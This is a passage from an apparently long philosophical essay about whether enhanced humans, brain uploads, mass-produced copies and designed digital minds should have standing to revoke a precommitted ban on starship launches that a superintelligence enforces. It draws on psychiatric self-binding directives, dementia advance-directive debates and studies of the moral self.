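Ulysses's crew could ignore his pleas because they expected him to judge worse at the mast than when he gave the order. Centuries of ordinary change weaken that reason, since a survivor may be no better or worse a judge at 530 than she was at 30. Cognitive enhancement could reverse the crew's reasoning. If a treatment gave the voters far better memory and reasoning, and they then ordered the launch, the superintelligence would be enforcing the decision of less capable people against more capable ones.

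### Overriding a later self in psychiatry

Psychiatry already has rules for overriding a later self, mainly because of bipolar disorder. People with this illness go through episodes of mania or depression and recover in between. Someone who has lost her savings in one episode may want doctors to treat her early in the next, even if she refuses at the time. A self-binding directive instructs them to do so. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the 1970s and to patients who knew from experience what happens when treatment comes too late.

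Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, which compares three European countries, describes the Dutch procedure. Patients must be at least 16 and must write the directive with the professional who treats them. An independent physician must confirm that they have the mental capacity to understand and weigh the decision. The directive must describe when doctors should step in, what treatment they should give, how long it may last and when they must stop. Getting legal permission to act on it can take more than four weeks, which is a long time when the aim is to treat an episode early.

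The launch ban has almost none of these safeguards. Nobody certified that the first voters were thinking clearly, and the voters did not list any symptoms that would identify the state of mind they feared.

Even with the safeguards, timing remains a problem, because doctors have to step in early in an episode to do much good, and the patient may still have capacity then. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that people who propose such contracts usually mean them to apply when the patient is probably legally competent. Doctors would then be using the patient's own earlier prediction to override her when the law would normally let her decide.

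Many patients want this anyway. In late 2017 Gergel and colleagues surveyed 932 people with bipolar disorder through a British charity. They asked whether a care plan should stand even if its author no longer agrees with it during an episode, and 77 per cent thought this was a good idea while 10 per cent did not. Of the 463 supporters who gave usable reasons, 89 per cent wrote that illness distorts their thinking, whereas 40 per cent of the 65 opponents who gave usable reasons defended their thinking when unwell as valid. Fewer than 6 per cent of the charity's mailing list completed the questionnaire, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject. However, in two surveys that *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar* reviews, only between 6 and 17 per cent of people with the disorder had formally requested or refused a treatment in advance.

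The supporters' answers deserve weight because many of them have been both ill and well. Of the people who gave reasons, 62 per cent had been in hospital for their mental health at least once, and after each recovery they could look back on what they had wanted while ill. None of the first voters had been enhanced and then returned to their earlier state to describe the experience.

### When the later self is the better judge

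Suppose an independent physician examined the enhanced voters as Dutch law requires for patients, asking whether they understood the proposal, remembered the arguments and could weigh the risks. They would pass more easily than the voters who adopted the ban. The greater the enhancement, the harder it is to justify refusing these voters on the grounds that they are incompetent. But a greater enhancement is also more likely to have changed what they want, which is when the original voters would most have wanted a safeguard.

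*How to End Our Stories* (Toomey, 2021) describes two theories of when the law should respect a changed person's decision. Under cognitivism, this depends on how well the person's brain is working at the time, so the enhanced voters' order would be accepted at once. Under essentialism, it depends on whether the decision fits the person's established values. An enhanced voter's brilliance doesn't show that it does, because brilliant people can pursue aims they would once have found repellent.

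People in a manic episode often feel that they are thinking faster and more clearly than ever, even when their judgment is impaired. Enhanced voters might feel the same, though unlike most manic patients they could have test results to support the feeling. Those results would show that they were good at finding ways to get what they wanted, but not whether the treatment had also changed what they wanted.

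### Reasoning and motives

A voter might back the ban because she fears that the first to launch would rule everyone else. After a treatment improves her memory and reasoning, she finds an error in the old calculations and shows that a fleet leaving ten years later could still claim a fair share. She fears domination as much as before but no longer expects a launch to cause it, so she can fairly claim to be correcting her own decision.

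Her neighbour takes a treatment that makes him bolder. He has learned nothing new about the race, but it no longer frightens him. He is closer to the Russian in Parfit's example, who wanted his estates back once he had lost his ideals.

Few real cases would be so clear. Better memory can change what people care about, since someone who vividly remembers every humiliation may become less forgiving. A voter who reasons better may see that two of her values conflict, but she can't decide by logic alone which to give up. And people who understand themselves better may decide to adjust their own motives. A person could fully approve of each step, and the careful voter could end up as bold as her neighbour without taking his treatment.

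Treatments can also affect motives by accident. In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a man whose brain implant relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic. With the implant off he was lucid but bedridden. His doctors switched it off to ask what he wanted, and he chose to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a "Threat" to Neurosurgical Patients?* discusses a proposal to use Ulysses contracts for brain interventions that might change a patient's personality.

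If the voters' enhancement were reversible, the superintelligence could switch it off and ask them again, as the Dutch doctors did. A voter who still wanted the launch would have answered the suspicion that the treatment had caused her choice, but a change of mind would be harder to interpret, since she might simply have stopped understanding her own argument.

### Better interpreters or strangers

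"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the best-known reason for trusting improved versions of ourselves. It proposes that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished they were. In Yudkowsky's example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who understood what he was after would give him box B. Enhanced voters could similarly claim that the first voters chose the ban to protect people from a ruinous race, and that they themselves now know of something that protects people better.

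Yudkowsky was describing an idealised forecast, however, and actual enhancement might fall well short of it. A real treatment comes from a particular laboratory, and people may take it to keep their jobs. It could easily help them know more and think faster without making them more like the people they had wished to be.

The bioethicist David DeGrazia offers a way to separate the voters' standing from their wisdom. In *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005), he argues that each of us is a living organism and remains the same individual for as long as that organism survives. Enhancement can alter a person's narrative identity, her sense of who she is and how the parts of her life fit together. If she alters it freely, the new self-conception is her own. On this view, an enhanced voter is still an original authoriser, with whatever duties and rights of release go with that, even if she seems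 strange to her old friends. We cannot infer from this whether she is right to want the launch.

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposes radical enhancement, argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that improving human abilities far beyond their present range could cut people off from the experiences that give their lives meaning. Someone who enjoyed learning the violin might no longer enjoy it once she could master any piece in a second. His argument raises a doubt about whether enhanced people could still speak for the original values. The first voters may have wanted a future in which no nation ruled the others, and people with vastly greater minds could know this but find it trivial.

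If Agar is right, being a better interpreter is not enough. A historian can explain why medieval towns fought over the bones of saints without valuing relics herself. Yudkowsky's argument works only if people understand the old aim better and still share it. But Agar's prediction concerns very large changes, so it gives no reason to distrust someone whose treatment merely helps her follow long calculations.

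### Margo's directive

Philosophers writing about changed people and their earlier instructions have mostly discussed dementia. Their standard case is Margo, a patient whom a medical student described as remarkably happy. Bae's *Interpreting and improving advance directives* presents her as having written a directive about her care in case she developed dementia. She believed that dementia would take away capacities essential to a worthwhile life, including self-awareness. Suppose the directive is to let her die, and she now has an infection that doctors could easily cure.

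Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests but can no longer form opinions about her critical interests, so her earlier opinion is the only one she has on how her life should go.

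Rebecca Dresser replied in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995) that doctors should attend to the patient in front of them. She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives an overall shape. She also pointed out that Margo made her choice without knowing what dementia would be like for her and can no longer revise it.

Dworkin and Dresser disagree about Margo, but both their arguments support letting an enhanced voter change her mind. She can still form opinions about her life as a whole, so Dworkin has no reason to prefer the opinion she held a century ago. Dresser would listen to her because she is the person now living with the decision. Dworkin's argument would support the earlier vote only if the treatment had destroyed her ability to reconsider what she lives for.

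Another dispute is about whether the patient is still the person who signed. *Research Advance Directives*, on consent to dementia research, calls this the "changing selves" argument. Allen Buchanan had answered a version of it in "Advance Directives and the Personal Identity Problem" (1988). He argued that brain damage severe enough to end the signer's existence will usually leave no person behind. The signer's wishes can then govern what happens to her body, much as a will governs an estate, without wronging anybody.

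Buchanan's answer would not help defend the ban. If enhancement ended the voter's existence, the enhanced successor would be a person with the same claims as any newcomer.

Walsh, in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, goes further than Dresser in defending the changed patient. She treats dementia as a transformative experience, the philosopher L. A. Paul's term for an experience that teaches people something they could not have known beforehand and changes what they care about. Walsh argues that preferences formed this way are legitimate. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* discusses the problem this raises for anyone signing a directive in advance. A healthy person may think that watching children's television is no way to live, but she is judging before dementia has changed what she cares about.

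*On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* considers enhancement in the same terms. Someone deciding whether to take a treatment can't work out what life afterwards would be like, and the first voters had the same problem when they decided what their successors must never do. But Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, replies to Walsh that the reasons for honouring many directives still hold. The same may be true of the ban, because a voter who feared what a launch would do to other people did not need to know what it would be like to be an enhanced person who wanted a launch.

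### Which changes seem to make a new person

Psychologists have tested which changes lead people to say that someone is no longer the same person. In *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), 148 Americans read about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim. The average was 2.3 if Jim's mind was unaffected, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he lost his memories and 4.8 if he lost his moral conscience.

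Another 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person. Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, asked participants a similar question about themselves. Each participant considered 40 characteristics, and the researchers told one group simply that each would "change". The average ratings are on a scale from 0, for the same person, to 100, for a completely different person or "not at all" oneself.

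| What changes | Someone else, after a pill (Strohminger and Nichols) | Oneself, in future (Molouki and Bartels) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61 | 63 |
| Personality | 52 | 48 |
| Preferences and desires | 40 | 37 |
| Memories | 39 | 26 |
| Perception | 38 | not asked |

Better reasoning seems to matter less to a person's perceived identity than morality or personality. Strohminger and Nichols asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend after 40 years. Becoming better at planning ahead scored 39 out of 100 for its effect on the friend's true self, while becoming more honest or more generous scored 61 and becoming cruel scored 71. In another experiment, on reincarnation, participants chose which of two traits would survive into the next life. They picked honesty in 89 per cent of its pairings and intelligence in 38 per cent. *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's replication database,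 lists a successful replication by Feldman and Wong in 2025.

These answers fit the distinction between reasoning and motives. The voter who found an error in the calculations would probably still seem herself to her friends. So might someone who had only changed her mind about the ban, because reasonable people had disagreed about it from the start. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that people think a change in controversial moral beliefs alters a person less than a change in widely shared ones, such as beliefs about murder.

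Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that the participants were judging similarity rather than identity. A man who loses his conscience may seem like a different person, but he still owes his old debts and can use his old passport. Everyday English makes similarity and identity easy to confuse. Lithuanian has separate phrases for them, and when researchers used those phrases to make the difference clear, participants became more willing to say that a man without his memories was still the same person.

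In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) tried to meet the objection by adding a practical choice. They asked 290 Americans to imagine that a scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone they loved, and that only one of the two patients could live. If neither patient's mind had otherwise changed, 18 per cent said neither was their loved one. If both had lost their consciences, 40 per cent said so. The researchers concluded from the answers about whom to save and protect that people were tracking something like identity. The results don't show that anyone would cancel a debt or a vote, and they may only show that people feel fewer duties towards someone who has stopped caring about them.

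### Change for the better

Participants rated changes as much less disruptive to the self when they were improvements. Molouki and Bartels told one of their other two groups that each characteristic would improve, and the other that it would worsen. Averaged over all 40 characteristics, the disruption rating was 27 for improvement and 50 for worsening. Change in an unspecified direction was rated 44, much closer to worsening.

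Expectations also mattered. In a second study, with 299 people, the worsening of a trait scored 72 for disruption to the self when participants had expected the trait to stay the same, but only 39 when they had expected it to get worse. Improvement in a trait they had expected to get worse scored 43, about the same as the expected decline. People might therefore feel that an enhancement they had planned for was part of growing up, but that the same treatment given without warning had replaced them.

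Moral change can disrupt identity even when it is an improvement. *Investigating the Moral Self* cites work by Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols in which moral change, for better or worse, disrupted identity more than memory loss did. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* notes that the direction of change may influence how people evaluate cognitive enhancement and whether they think an advance directive applies.

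Brian Earp, Stephen Latham and Tobia began testing judgements about advance directives in 2020. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022) at Harvard describes a later, larger experiment by Earp, Latham, Ivar Hannikainen and Samuel Dale, based on the classic philosophical cases. Participants who thought the patient was still her "true self" tended to favour her current wishes over her directive. In *Advance medical decision-making differs across first- and third-person perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked 1,445 Americans about a person who had one preference while competent and the opposite one after serious decline. Participants were more willing to follow the later preference when the patient was somebody else than when they imagined themselves as the patient. The sample was not representative even of Americans, as noted in *The Psychologist*.

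The first voters were like someone writing her own advance directive, and people who do that seem to trust their present selves. Other people who met these voters a century later might be more willing to listen to what the voters wanted by then. The patients in these experiments had declined mentally, so an enhanced person could expect bystanders to defer to her at least as much.

### A judge with the new values

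The experiments make it hard to settle the voters' standing by asking whether they have improved. Strohminger and Nichols mention earlier research in which people's willingness to attribute a moral change to someone's true self depended on their own moral beliefs. If a treatment makes the voters less afraid of competition, they will say it cured their timidity, while the first voters would have said it made them reckless. Each group judges the treatment by its own values, and the enhanced voters got theirs from the treatment itself.

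Asking enhanced people how they feel about the change is of little use in judging whether they are wiser. People who choose a treatment usually want its effects, and Molouki and Bartels found that getting what they want helps people feel like themselves. In their study of 310 people, a trait that participants wanted to improve scored 15 for disruption if it improved and 33 if it stayed the same. Someone who wanted to become bolder might feel more like herself if the treatment worked than if it failed.

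Reasoning is easier to judge fairly than motives, because both sides can agree in advance on a set of forecasts or proofs and then see who does better. No similar test exists for motives, but people do have standards that they admit to falling short of. If most first voters believed that they ought to care more about foreigners, a treatment that made them do so would be an improvement by their own standards. They would need to have recorded that belief before the treatment, because enhanced people may wrongly remember having wanted the change.

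A proposal about joined minds has the same problem. *When Two Become One*, on technology that links one brain to another, suggests that people could write a directive to end the merger if it carried them too far from their core values. By then, the merged mind would be deciding whether the old values were worth going back to, unless somebody outside it had the power to end the merger.

### Convictions that nobody can reopen

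Enhancement might also prevent any demand to revoke the ban, because its supporters could make their own loyalty to it permanent. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects that people besides fanatics would do such things. People might fix a belief to prove their loyalty to a cause, or because their community pressured them to find certain opinions unthinkable.

People might even have a respectable motive for permanently fixing their own views on the starship ban. Nations that fear each other's starships need assurances, and an aversion to launching that a doctor could verify and nobody could remove would be an excellent one. If 60 per cent of voters took a treatment that gave them this aversion, the other 40 per cent couldn't win a vote to lift the ban, however good the evidence for a safe launch, and the superintelligence would never have to refuse such a request. Newcomers could eventually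 outvote the treated voters, but not if the treatment had become a condition of citizenship.

A voter could make one of her values permanent without fixing her opinion of the ban itself. MacAskill gives the example of someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that desire. The second desire protects the first, so a casual choice made when the technology is new could determine what the person values from then on. He thinks such changes would be easiest for digital people, whose beliefs exist as code or numerical weights that an engineer could edit, but that biological brains might eventually allow them too.

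Permanent support would be poor evidence that the ban was wise. A physician assessing the voter's capacity would ask whether the voter could take in and weigh new information, and on this subject she could not, however brilliant she was on others. Likewise, a population that had made its longing for the stars permanent would demand the launch whatever anyone discovered about the danger. It helps to ask such people what evidence would change their minds. Those who can describe some have a better claim to have judged the question.

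### Three ways to test a demand for release

One useful check is whether the enhancement creates the temptation that the first voters foresaw. Those voters feared ambition, so if a treatment makes people more ambitious, their request for a launch is a symptom of what the ban was meant to withstand. A psychiatric directive might similarly list sleepless nights and wild spending as signs of illness. It would also matter who had promoted the treatment, since a coalition planning to launch first would gain from a bolder electorate.

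The check is only as good as the original forecast. The first voters could not list treatments that nobody had invented, so a treatment's absence from their list doesn't show that it is harmless. They could also have cheated by listing any disagreement as a symptom. If a patient's directive counted every wish to revoke it as proof of madness, even a healthy patient's wish would be dismissed.

Another check is whether enhanced people can explain their reasons to unenhanced people. This is promising because following an argument is often much easier than finding it. Ordinary engineers might never have invented a cheat-proof way of dividing the stars, but they could inspect the design and look for ways to cheat. Yudkowsky made a related distinction between wishes our present selves would accept after some explanation and wishes they would find incomprehensible.

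People with much greater abilities might talk their audience into almost anything, and the audience could mistake this persuasion for explanation. The audience should therefore also hear from enhanced people who oppose the launch. It should ask for claims it can test, such as predictions about a small trial fleet that could go no further than the outer planets. Some reasons may be sound but too hard to explain, as most mathematics is to a five-year-old. A good explanation is therefore strong evidence for the launch, while the lack of one is weaker evidence against it. Even a clear explanation may not help if it comes down to motive. For example, if enhanced people explain that they are no longer afraid, that gives people who are still afraid no reason to support the launch.

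The remaining check is whether people enhanced by different routes agree. If only those with one company's implant want the launch, the implant is probably the cause. Suppose each treatment has a one in five chance of producing a mistaken desire to launch. If three treatments work independently, the chance that all three do so is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Agreement among people who took a memory drug, people with implants and people who had spent a century in study would then be good evidence that the desire was not a mistake. Yudkowsky similarly wanted his forecast of people's improved wishes to count only where those wishes converged.

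The calculation holds only if the routes are independent. If the same superintelligence designed every treatment, one error could affect all of them, and the chance of a shared mistake could be as high as the original 20 per cent. Enhanced people might also agree because they share an interest in the launch. Whichever treatment they had taken, they would be the best qualified to run the new settlements. Support from enhanced people who stood to lose from the launch would therefore be stronger evidence than further support from those who would command the ships.

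The checks can also give conflicting results. Enhanced people of every kind might favour the launch, including those who would lose by it, while none could make their reasons clear to anyone else. They might agree because the launch is wise for reasons that ordinary minds can't follow, but it would be just as natural for them to agree if every way of enhancing a mind happened to weaken the fear that led the first voters to forbid it.

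## Deciding which uploads, copies and designed minds have a say

A voter remains one person with one past however much enhancement changes her, but a digital mind might share its past with hundreds of others, or have no past before the day its makers started it. Suppose that several digital minds ask for ballots at the second vote. They include an upload of a woman who at 30 voted for the ban, 201 copies of a man who wants the launch, and a designed mind whose makers gave it a love of exploration.

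The registrar has to decide whether each upload, copy or designed mind may vote, and whether any of them is an original authoriser with the power to release the superintelligence. Anyone who has to live under the ban has some claim to a vote, whenever they came into existence, but only someone who gave the original instruction can withdraw it on the ground that it was theirs.

### An upload that remembers the first vote

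Engineers might upload the woman in two ways. In gradual replacement, they replace her neurons a few at a time with artificial ones that do the same job, until her brain contains no living cells. In scan-and-copy uploading, they scan her brain, probably destroying it, and build a working model from the data. Both methods would produce a mind that remembers the ballot and the fear behind it. Many people would feel safer with gradual replacement because nobody switches the woman off.

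Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends that preference against Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who argued in 2016 that either both methods preserve a person or neither does. Their argument relies on an imaginary case in which engineers replace all of a woman's neurons at the same instant. This would leave an artificial brain in her skull, while a scan could produce a physically identical brain somewhere else. The two cases differ only in distance, and it is hard to believe that she would survive a move of 93 centimetres but not one of 94.

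Wiley and Koene treat speed the same way. At 1,000 neurons a second, gradual replacement would take about 1,000 days. Engineers could increase the speed little by little until they replaced the whole brain at once, and no single increase looks like the one that kills her. If so, gradual replacement is equivalent to instant replacement, which is equivalent to scanning.

Weber replies that speed matters even for ordinary objects. A car that gets a new part at each service remains the same car, but if the mechanics replaced every part overnight, the owner would drive home in a different one. His reason is that a lasting object causes its own later states, and a new part belongs to the object only after working alongside the old parts for a while. In his example, an object has 100 parts and a new part takes three units of time to settle in. Replacing one part per unit leaves 97 per cent of the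 parts settled after ten units. Replacing five per unit leaves 85 per cent settled, replacing ten leaves 70 per cent, and replacing all the parts at once leaves none.

Slow replacement therefore keeps one brain in existence while its material changes, whereas scanning makes another brain. Weber considers the standard theory of personal identity to be that people survive only if their brain does. On that theory, the woman would survive gradual replacement but not a scan. He admits that the theory has an awkward consequence, since there must be either a sharp limit somewhere between slow and instant replacement or a range of speeds at which it is indeterminate whether she survived. Electoral law could handle this because it already imposes sharp limits on gradual changes, as when a teenager legally becomes an adult on a birthday.

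A registrar might also doubt that an upload has any experiences at all. Some philosophers think that only living tissue can support them, in which case gradual replacement would slowly end the woman's mental life even though she kept campaigning. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* gives a common reply. Each artificial neuron sends exactly the signals that the old one would have sent, so her behaviour never changes. If her thoughts were growing dimmer, she could notice and say so, which would be a change in behaviour. A sceptic can accept that she would never report a loss, but answer that she would behave the same way if she had lost the ability to notice it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was an 88 per cent chance that a brain simulation could in principle have experiences.

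Weber's argument is about survival and does not discuss promises. One way to extend it to consent is to add that only the person who gave consent can withdraw it. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a signature commits nobody, because the person it names did not sign. On this view, an upload from a scan could inherit the woman's house, which she can leave to anyone, but not her standing as someone who authorised the precommitment. Beck's reply to Parfit implies that her vote would not bind the upload either.

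On Parfit's theory, by contrast, what matters is memories, intentions and traits of character, and a good scan preserves all of them. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative claims from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, holds that an emulation of a person's brain can amount to survival, much as waking from a coma does.

The disagreement is clearest if somebody scans the woman the day after the first vote, stores the file and first runs it five hundred years later. The upload then remembers the campaign as last week, while the woman, now 530, remembers nothing of it. The upload has more authority than she does if authority comes from psychological closeness to the person who voted, but she has all of it if authority comes from an unbroken life.

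The stored upload could explain exactly what the woman had feared, and whether a cheat-proof way of dividing the stars would have satisfied her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar use for saved states of a digital mind, which could approve or veto later changes to it. Giving the upload her power of release is riskier, because it would be deciding for a world it had never lived in. Whoever controlled the archive could also choose which version to wake, and might pick one saved when she was wavering.

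Suppose instead that the scan is harmless, so the woman and her upload are both alive and disagree about the launch. They cannot both be the one person who cast her ballot. The simplest rule would let her keep her standing and treat the upload as a newcomer. But if uploads could inherit a voter's standing only when the scan killed the voter, people who wanted their uploads to succeed them would have a reason to choose a fatal scan.

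If engineers slowly replaced a person's neurons, she should count as a survivor, since both Weber's theory and Parfit's support her claim. Scanned uploads have a more doubtful claim, but a mistake about them would do limited harm as long as each ballot from the first vote gave standing to only one claimant at a time. If ten million authorisers died and one upload succeeded each of them, the number of people with a power of release would stay the same. It would rise only if somebody made more than one upload of the same authoriser.

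### When one voter can become hundreds

Giving every adult one vote works partly because adults take so long to produce. A parent who wanted an extra vote would have to raise a child for 18 years, and the child might then vote the other way. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that digital minds remove both obstacles, because anyone with the hardware can copy one quickly and exactly. They expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop people from winning elections by paying for the most "voting-clones". The later *Propositions*, also by Bostrom and Shulman, argues that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

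If every copy gets a vote, one person can overturn a precommitment by copying himself. Suppose 600 people in an electorate of 1,000 want to keep a ban on a launch and 400 want to revoke it. One of the 400 makes 201 copies of himself, who all agree with him, and the ban is revoked by 601 votes to 600, though nobody has offered a new argument or changed anyone's mind. If two supporters of the ban then make one copy each, the ban wins by 602 to 601. After that, the result depends on which side can afford more computers to run copies.

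A bigger electorate gives only modest protection. The number of copies needed is always one more than the margin, so if eight billion people split in the same proportions, the man needs about 1.6 billion copies. If he and his copies can double their number every month, he will have enough in 31 months.

Four rules might deal with the copies. The table shows the result under each, assuming the copies keep the man's opinion and nobody else joins, dies or changes their mind.

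| Rule | Result on the day after copying | Result 30 years later |
|---|---|---|
| A vote for each copy | Launch, 601 to 600 | Launch, 601 to 600 |
| One vote shared among the man and his copies | Ban, 600 to 400 | Ban, 600 to 400 |
| A vote after a wait of 20 years | Ban, 600 to 400 | Launch, 601 to 600 |
| A vote after real divergence | Ban, 600 to 400 | Launch, if all 201 copies have diverged in other ways |

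The case for giving each copy a vote is that each would be a person with its own life. Shulman and Bostrom propose a principle of non-discrimination, under which two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence. In a scenario that Cold Takes describes, copies have their own legal rights and owe their creators nothing. Anyone who makes a copy must also first pay for enough computing to let it live for a reasonably long time. This rule would prevent people from creating copies just to vote and then deleting them. However, it would not deter someone who expected the launch to give him a galaxy, and only the rich could afford to create extra voters.

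Copies are also easier to manipulate as a group than 201 strangers. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could experiment on some copies of a mind to find its weaknesses, then exploit them in the others. A campaigner could test speeches on one copy until one worked, then use it on the rest. The copies' votes might all change together, even if the man had made them for innocent reasons.

Shulman and Bostrom mention that a creator might have to share his voting power with his copies. In the example, the man and his 201 copies would each have 1/202 of a vote, so he would gain nothing by making them. The rule suits the copies on the day he makes them, because they all have the same opinions, but it suits them badly 50 years later, when one may have become a surgeon with three children and another a monk. Each would still have 1/202 of a vote because of the man's decision to make 201 copies,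 which he took before either of them existed.

Sharing one vote among copies also creates a new way to cheat. Suppose that the ban's supporters are themselves uploads, and that a thief steals one supporter's file, makes 99 copies of her and edits them all to want the launch. She now has a hundredth of a vote, and the copies cast the other 99 hundredths for the launch. Doing this to 102 of the 600 supporters would carry the launch by about 501 votes to 499. The rule would therefore have to exclude copies that a person had not agreed to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* suggests that governments could ban attempts to simulate any living person without their consent, but someone willing to steal a file might ignore that ban too.

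A waiting period treats copies more like children. It would give everyone time to notice a sudden growth in the electorate, and give the copies time to live under the law before voting on it. A patient faction could start copying early, though, so the population would need to track future voters as well as present ones. It would also have to decide how to measure the wait. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than humans. If the law counted a copy's own time, a copy running at a thousand times human speed would complete a 20-year wait in about a week. If the law counted calendar years, the same copy would wait 20,000 years of its own time, and a file that nobody had run could qualify while in storage.

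Incumbents could abuse a waiting period too. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour frequently deleting old minds and replacing them with newer versions. A company that replaced its digital workers every 19 years would employ millions of people who never reached voting age.

Requiring real divergence comes closest to addressing the reason for doubting the copies, which is that a new copy thinks exactly as the original does. After a separate career and marriage, the copy is a different person, and its agreement with the original means more. But the test cannot require disagreement about the ban. Identical twins each have a vote even if they agree about everything, and a copy should not have to reject its original's politics to get one. If the test measured differences in memory and character instead, the man could satisfy it by giving each copy a different hobby and city while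 making sure that they all stayed interested in the stars.

If he left their opinions alone, living apart would probably lead some of the copies to change their minds. A single defector would save the ban in the example. But he could still win by making more copies. If he expected a tenth of them to defect, he could make 251 instead of 201.

A combination of sharing and divergence looks fairest to both the old electorate and the copies. Copies would share one vote at first and earn full votes as their lives separated. This would still reward anyone patient enough to make copies decades before a vote. Any rule that eventually gives copies full votes has this weakness, but withholding full votes permanently would leave some people with a fraction of a vote for life. A civilisation that dislikes both results has to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest quotas, or a bond that parents would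 post to cover their offspring's needs.

Copying also makes it harder to count the original authorisers. If all 1,000 voters in the example took part in the first vote, 1,201 minds now remember casting 1,000 ballots. The man consented once, so he and his copies share at most one power of release. Bostrom and Shulman think that closely related digital minds may share rights and responsibilities, just as we hold a person responsible for what her earlier self did. Somebody must still decide whether one copy can act for all or whether all must agree. People who want the launch can exploit the first rule by making copies until one asks for it, while those who want the ban can exploit the second by making a single copy that refuses to lift it.

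### Minds that agreed to nothing

A designed mind did not vote on the ban, but it may have more to lose from it than any human. Cold Takes notes that digital people could live comfortably anywhere computers run, which would make them well suited to settling other stars. If those affected by a decision should have power over it, as Gosseries argues, designed minds have a strong claim to vote on the launch.

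The makers of designed minds may have decided how those minds will vote. A company that wants to launch could build minds that strongly want to travel to the stars, and 201 of them would change the result in the electorate of 1,000, just as the copies did. These minds would have different names, memories and characters, so a rule about copies would not cover them.

Makers can just as easily build minds that want to keep the ban, and they may have better motives for doing so. Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the institutions that protect humans, and who would design their successors to want the same. They offer this as a way for a human minority to remain safe among much more capable beings. A government could protect a launch ban in the same way, so the superintelligence might never receive an order it had to refuse.

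In the Forethought essay, MacAskill treats designed successors as a cause of lock-in for this reason. He thinks a ruler who could design his subjects would make them approve of him and would then have no need to watch them, so people are wrong to picture a future dictatorship whose population secretly hates it, as in *The Handmaid's Tale*. Lock-in could also happen without a ruler if ordinary people made sure the next generation shared their moral views.

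The ban can lose its majority within three generations if some children reject their parents' opinions. Suppose that 60 per cent of one generation support the ban, and that supporters and opponents have equally many children. If one in ten of the supporters' children come to reject the ban and one in fifty of the opponents' children come to accept it, support falls to 55 per cent in the next generation, 50 per cent in the second and 46 per cent in the third. If all parents could choose their children's opinions and chose their own, support would stay at 60 per cent for ever, whatever anyone discovered about the danger.

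Defenders of designed minds can reply that nobody chooses her own starting values. Parents and schools try to shape children's values, and states still let them vote at 18. But the young often vote differently from their elders, as Britain's newest voters did over Brexit. Naturalised citizens have also gone through a process that favours certain values. To become an American citizen, an immigrant usually has to live in the country for several years, pass a test on its history and government, and swear to support the Constitution. The state selects and instructs her, but it did not design her character, and she can still campaign to amend the Constitution after taking the oath.

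Shulman and Bostrom ask whether designing a mind's preferences is worse than educating a child. They note that many people would object to genetically engineering a child for obedience, because it bypasses the child's own mind and will. They see two differences in the digital case. Programmers may have no neutral default, since they have to train a mind towards something. An engineered preference might also conflict with the rest of a human child's personality, whereas a digital mind could be free of such conflict.

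Because there is no default set of values, makers can't be blamed for choosing a mind's values, but they are still responsible for which ones they choose. A company can, for example, avoid values that would win the company a referendum. The absence of inner conflict may be good for the mind, but it makes the electoral problem worse because it removes one reason for the mind to question its values. A child, by contrast, may start to question what her parents taught her because her upbringing clashes with her temperament.

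Voting lets people give their judgement and protect their interests. If a company builds a million minds to believe that the launch is safe, their agreement is no better evidence of safety than the company's own opinion. But designed minds still have interests to protect. A mind made to long for the stars will suffer under the ban as much as if the longing had arisen naturally.

Yet makers could also exploit a concern for interests. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. They think engineers might create one by giving it unusually intense pleasures or, more controversially, unusually strong preferences. If the population weighed interests by their strength, a company could build one mind that wanted the launch more strongly than 600 humans together wanted the ban, instead of the 201 voters it would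 otherwise need.

### A permanent class of subjects

A cautious electorate might exclude all designed minds, because their makers could have chosen how they would vote. The objection is that this would create people who have to obey laws all their lives without ever having a say in them, whereas the founders' children can vote once they grow up. Any minds created by designed minds would also be excluded, even after designed minds had become most of the population.

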